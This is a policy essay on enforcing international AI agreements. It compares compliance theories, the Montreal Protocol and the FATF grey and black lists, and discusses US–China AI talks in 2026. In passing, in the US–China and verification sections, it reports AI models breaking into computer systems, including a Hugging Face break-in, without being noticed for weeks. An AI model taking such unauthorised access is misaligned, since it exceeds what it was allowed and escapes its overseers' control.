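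Research on systems not yet available for use is exempt too, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception might cover a test in which a model accesses people's private data, so the convention could be clearer than the AI Act about such tests.

If a party failed to act, however, the others could do little. Each party must set up independent oversight at home and report to a Conference of the Parties within two years. The Conference can make recommendations and help with the "friendly settlement" of disputes, but it can't impose a penalty. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose, and a party can leave on a few months' notice. On Abbott and colleagues' scales, the convention will score high on obligation but low on delegation.

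Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, calls the convention "expressive hard law" because it has the form of a treaty but so far works mainly as a signal. Signing improves a government's reputation without forcing it to change its laws at once. Signing still has some legal weight, since signatories must not defeat a treaty's purpose before they ratify it. The article also suggests that some governments are slow to ratify because the Conference would interpret the convention and monitor how they apply it. If they hesitate over a forum without penalties, they are unlikely to accept one that can punish them.

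### Help or punishment

Scholars have long disagreed about whether treaties need penalties. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) assumes that states tend to keep their agreements. It treats this assumption as useful but unproven, because nobody could count every time a state did or didn't comply. It argues that states negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and that officials then follow the rules by routine because recalculating the benefits every time would take too much effort.

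Chayes and Chayes think states that fall short of a treaty's requirements have seldom decided to cheat. The treaty may be ambiguous, the state may lack the capacity to carry it out, or the economic and social changes it requires may take years. Punishment does little to fix these problems, and Chayes and Chayes describe sanctions as "costly, difficult to mobilize, and of doubtful efficacy". In related work they recommend technical and financial help, better ways to settle disputes, and transparency, which can deter even deliberate cheating by making discovery more likely.

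Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but dispute what this proves. They imagine a school board member who finds that orchestras make no more mistakes at concerts after a 75% cut in rehearsals. The orchestras may have switched to easier music. States choose their treaties similarly and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. Chayes and Chayes themselves report in a footnote that members of the whaling convention fully respected its quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

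Downs and colleagues therefore look at the *depth* of cooperation, which is how far a treaty moves states from what they would have done without it. Their model shows why deeper treaties need more punishment. In the model, two states would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. Both gain from a treaty that lowers tariffs, but each would gain more by cheating. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. If one state cheats, the other suspends the treaty for a time. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs the threat of a two-period suspension, and even the threat of a permanent suspension can't support a cut of more than about 37%.

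This limit exists because future losses count for less than present gains. At the model's interest rate of 5%, a state that loses the treaty for two periods loses about 1.85 times the benefit of one period, and a state that loses it forever loses 19 times that benefit. If a state can gain more than 19 times that benefit by cheating once, no suspension will deter it. Deterrence could easily fail for frontier AI, because the model assumes that the cheating state will still want the other side's cooperation later. A government that expects a more capable AI system to give it a decisive lead may not want that cooperation.

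The historical evidence in the paper is mixed. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited aircraft carriers converted from battle cruisers to 33,000 tons, but two American ones came closer to 36,000, which ambiguity can't explain because the limit was set in tons. Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret. On the other hand, the START agreement cut American and Soviet strategic warheads by about 40% without any provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues argue that the cut may be less deep than it looks, since the Soviet political system that built the weapons no longer existed.

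Both accounts fit parts of the AI record. The Paris Call requires so little that its signatories will find it easy to keep their promises, as Downs and colleagues would expect. Chayes and Chayes can better explain why Japan and Australia are still working out which models their planned rules should cover, but lack of capacity doesn't explain the absence of a British law.

### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

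Downs and colleagues consider the Montreal Protocol shallow. They cite research suggesting that it only wrote down cuts polluters were already prepared to make, and they point out that most of the reductions came before states ratified it. This is a reasonable judgement of the first version, which 24 states and the European Community signed in 1987. It required members to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. Later versions were much deeper. Members agreed to give up CFCs completely, with a 1996 deadline for rich countries, and every UN member state has now joined.

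The protocol also gave non-members a reason to join. Members had to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. A non-member could avoid the bans by showing that it met the same limits. These bans were deferred sanctions between states, because governments knew the dates in advance and could avoid the penalty by joining in time.

Members also offered help. Developing countries got ten extra years to meet the limits, and from 1991 a fund covered their additional costs. When Russia could not meet the 1996 deadline, the other members supported funding for its transition but restricted its exports of the chemicals.

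The fund and the trade ban started within a few years of each other, so it's unclear from this case which had more effect. Russia's difficulties after the Soviet collapse fit Chayes and Chayes's account of states that break agreements because they lack the capacity to comply. The trade ban better explains why countries with growing chemical industries did not stay outside the agreement and sell to everyone else. Substitutes for CFCs also made the agreement cheaper to comply with, and AI developers have no equally easy substitute for a dangerous capability that customers want.

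### The lists of the Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering, is a closer model for AI because its standards are not a treaty. It assesses countries' laws and how well they work, and publicly lists countries with serious weaknesses. A country on the "grey list" agrees to fix these weaknesses by set deadlines. For the few on the "black list", the FATF asks other countries to apply extra checks and, in the worst cases, countermeasures such as limits on financial business.

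An earlier version of the list named 23 countries and territories in 2000 and 2001. The FATF called for countermeasures against only three of them, Nauru, Ukraine and Myanmar, and by October 2006 it had taken all 23 off the list after they made reforms.

In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse found that being on one of the newer lists made countries more likely to adopt laws against terrorist financing that met the FATF's standard. Much of the pressure came from banks and investors, which treat a listed country as riskier to do business in. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Monaco, though rich, is also working to get off the grey list, according to UA.News'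 *Monaco has signed the Council of Europe Protocol* (2026).

The FATF's record supports Downs and colleagues' claim that breaches must carry a penalty, but it also shows that other governments need not impose most of that penalty. Publishing an assessment can be enough, which is close to the transparency that Chayes and Chayes recommend. However, a country can pass a law to satisfy assessors and then hardly use it. The FATF has also been easier on powerful states. In 2016 its assessors found serious gaps in American rules for identifying who owns companies, but it did not list the United States.

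### How a rarely used threat can work

Few countries suffered the full penalty in either case, but a penalty can work without being fully imposed. If governments believe a threat, most of them change course before anyone carries it out, and only those it failed to move are left to punish. The number of sanctions imposed is therefore a misleading measure of how well the threat works.

However, sanctions can also go unused because the threat is empty. Downs and colleagues note that states used sanctions only once in the history of the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO). The accused state could veto retaliation under the GATT, whereas the WTO authorises retaliation unless all members reject it.

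One way to judge whether a threat is credible is to ask what would happen to a state that ignored it. Under the Montreal Protocol, the trade ban would begin on a known date without another vote, and it would cost members little because it also protected their own producers from foreign competition. Banks react to a FATF listing to protect themselves. Both penalties are credible because nobody has to make a new decision against their own interests to impose them.

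### A UN institution and Washington's refusal

The institution that the Call for Control asks UN members to explore would have no such penalty. It would convene states when a model crossed a capability threshold, which might help them agree on facts and resolve ambiguities, as Chayes and Chayes would want. But the proposal doesn't specify who would report the crossing. A developer's home government would have a reason to keep quiet, and the institution could detect the crossing itself only with access to the model.

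The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that the European Parliament voted 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution calling for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. Under the nuclear system, the International Atomic Energy Agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The United States and China can both veto those sanctions, so a copy of this system would be weakest against the two countries that lead in AI.

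President Trump has ruled out American support for any global controls on AI. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said at the UN General Assembly in September, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he took the same position in Shenzhen in November, opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

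Other governments could create an institution without the United States and hope that it joins later. The Montreal Protocol also began with a minority of states, but the United States, then one of the largest producers of CFCs, was among them. An AI institution without the United States would have no authority over most of the leading developers.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States has been more willing to talk to China directly. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September, they agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The Chinese statement schedules the next exchange for November, and the American one says "by November 2026". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI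 safety channel*, Trump also said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he was not looking to open up its technology to China.

The channel limits neither country's models, so in Downs and colleagues' terms it is shallow. It could still stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face would fit Triolo's description but probably not Chan's.

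Triolo also thinks both governments would first have to make their own large AI companies report serious incidents. The United States has no federal law requiring such reports, and California's law may not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Chayes and Chayes's diagnosis fits well here, because a government that wanted to warn the other side might not know that anything had happened.

In mid-November, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the notification mechanism was not yet operational and that the two countries relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the two countries would use talks at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems.

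By early December neither government had published an outcome of the November round or announced that the channel was working. The known result comes from the leaders' own meeting on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should take part in "any military decisions" involving AI, but he also said that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. These are quite different limits. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Xi urged the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

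The United States already has a penalty that hurts China but gives it no reason to keep a safety agreement. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including those in data centres abroad. These restrictions are meant to protect the American lead, and China can't get them lifted by making its models safer.

### What a deferred sanction between states would need

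A deferred sanction needs an agreed definition of a breach, a way to verify it, and a penalty that others are willing to impose despite the burden on themselves. The two older systems have all three.

| | Montreal Protocol | FATF lists | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed breach | Staying outside the protocol without meeting its limits | Serious weaknesses in controls on money laundering | None |
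| Verification | Public membership, and data on production and trade | Assessments by experts from other countries | Voluntary or negotiated access for some national institutes |
| Penalty | A ban on trade in the chemicals | Extra checks, and less money from banks and investors | None for neglecting safety |

The main objection to agreeing on what counts as a breach is that any definition precise enough to enforce will soon be out of date. A limit on computing power is easy to state, but over time developers can achieve the same capability with less of it. Chayes and Chayes add that states often choose vague wording because they can't agree on anything more exact, and that detailed rules create loopholes. Governments could avoid part of the problem by defining the breach as a failure to act, such as not passing a law on incident reporting by 2028. This duty would not need updating with each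 new model, but it would be fairly shallow because it would not limit what any model can do.

Verification is difficult because inspecting a model can reveal commercial and military secrets. The American government blocked foreign testing bodies from its companies' models for a time. Checking whether a state has passed a reporting law is much easier, but the incidents that matter most could still go unreported, since developers took weeks or months to notice some break-ins by their own models.

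A visible breach may also go unpunished. Chayes and Chayes describe Soviet radars that arguably broke a missile treaty because they stood as far as 400 kilometres inside the border. The United States did not react, and the Soviet Union later built another about 700 kilometres inside. Some observers thought the earlier lack of reaction had encouraged the Soviet Union to build it.

Governments may stay silent about a breach because punishing others is expensive. Suppose ten states could close their markets to a country that gained €3 billion by breaking an agreement. Each closure would cost that country €500 million and the state imposing it €200 million. If all ten acted, the country would lose €5 billion, more than it gained. If nine acted, it would still lose €4.5 billion, so each state has a reason to leave the job to the others. But if five states hold back, the penalty falls to €2.5 billion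 and the country still profits from the breach.

The problem is worse if the country is the United States. Most of the leading developers are American, so a government that shut out their models would hurt its own businesses and could expect retaliation. States can share such burdens when a leading power wants them to. According to VOA, the United States and nine partners announced a declaration on AI supply chains on 15 November, promising to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. The declaration contains no comparable promise about countries that neglect safety.

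A public list like that of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) would take fewer resources. An international body could name the governments that have no incident reporting law and leave investors, insurers and customers to respond. The list would put more pressure on countries that compete for data centres, such as Canada and Australia, than on the United States or China. Its effect would also depend on whether investors risked a penalty or loss by ignoring it. Banks avoid countries on the FATF's lists partly because regulators can fine them for handling illicit money, but an investor in an untested AI model faces no such fine.
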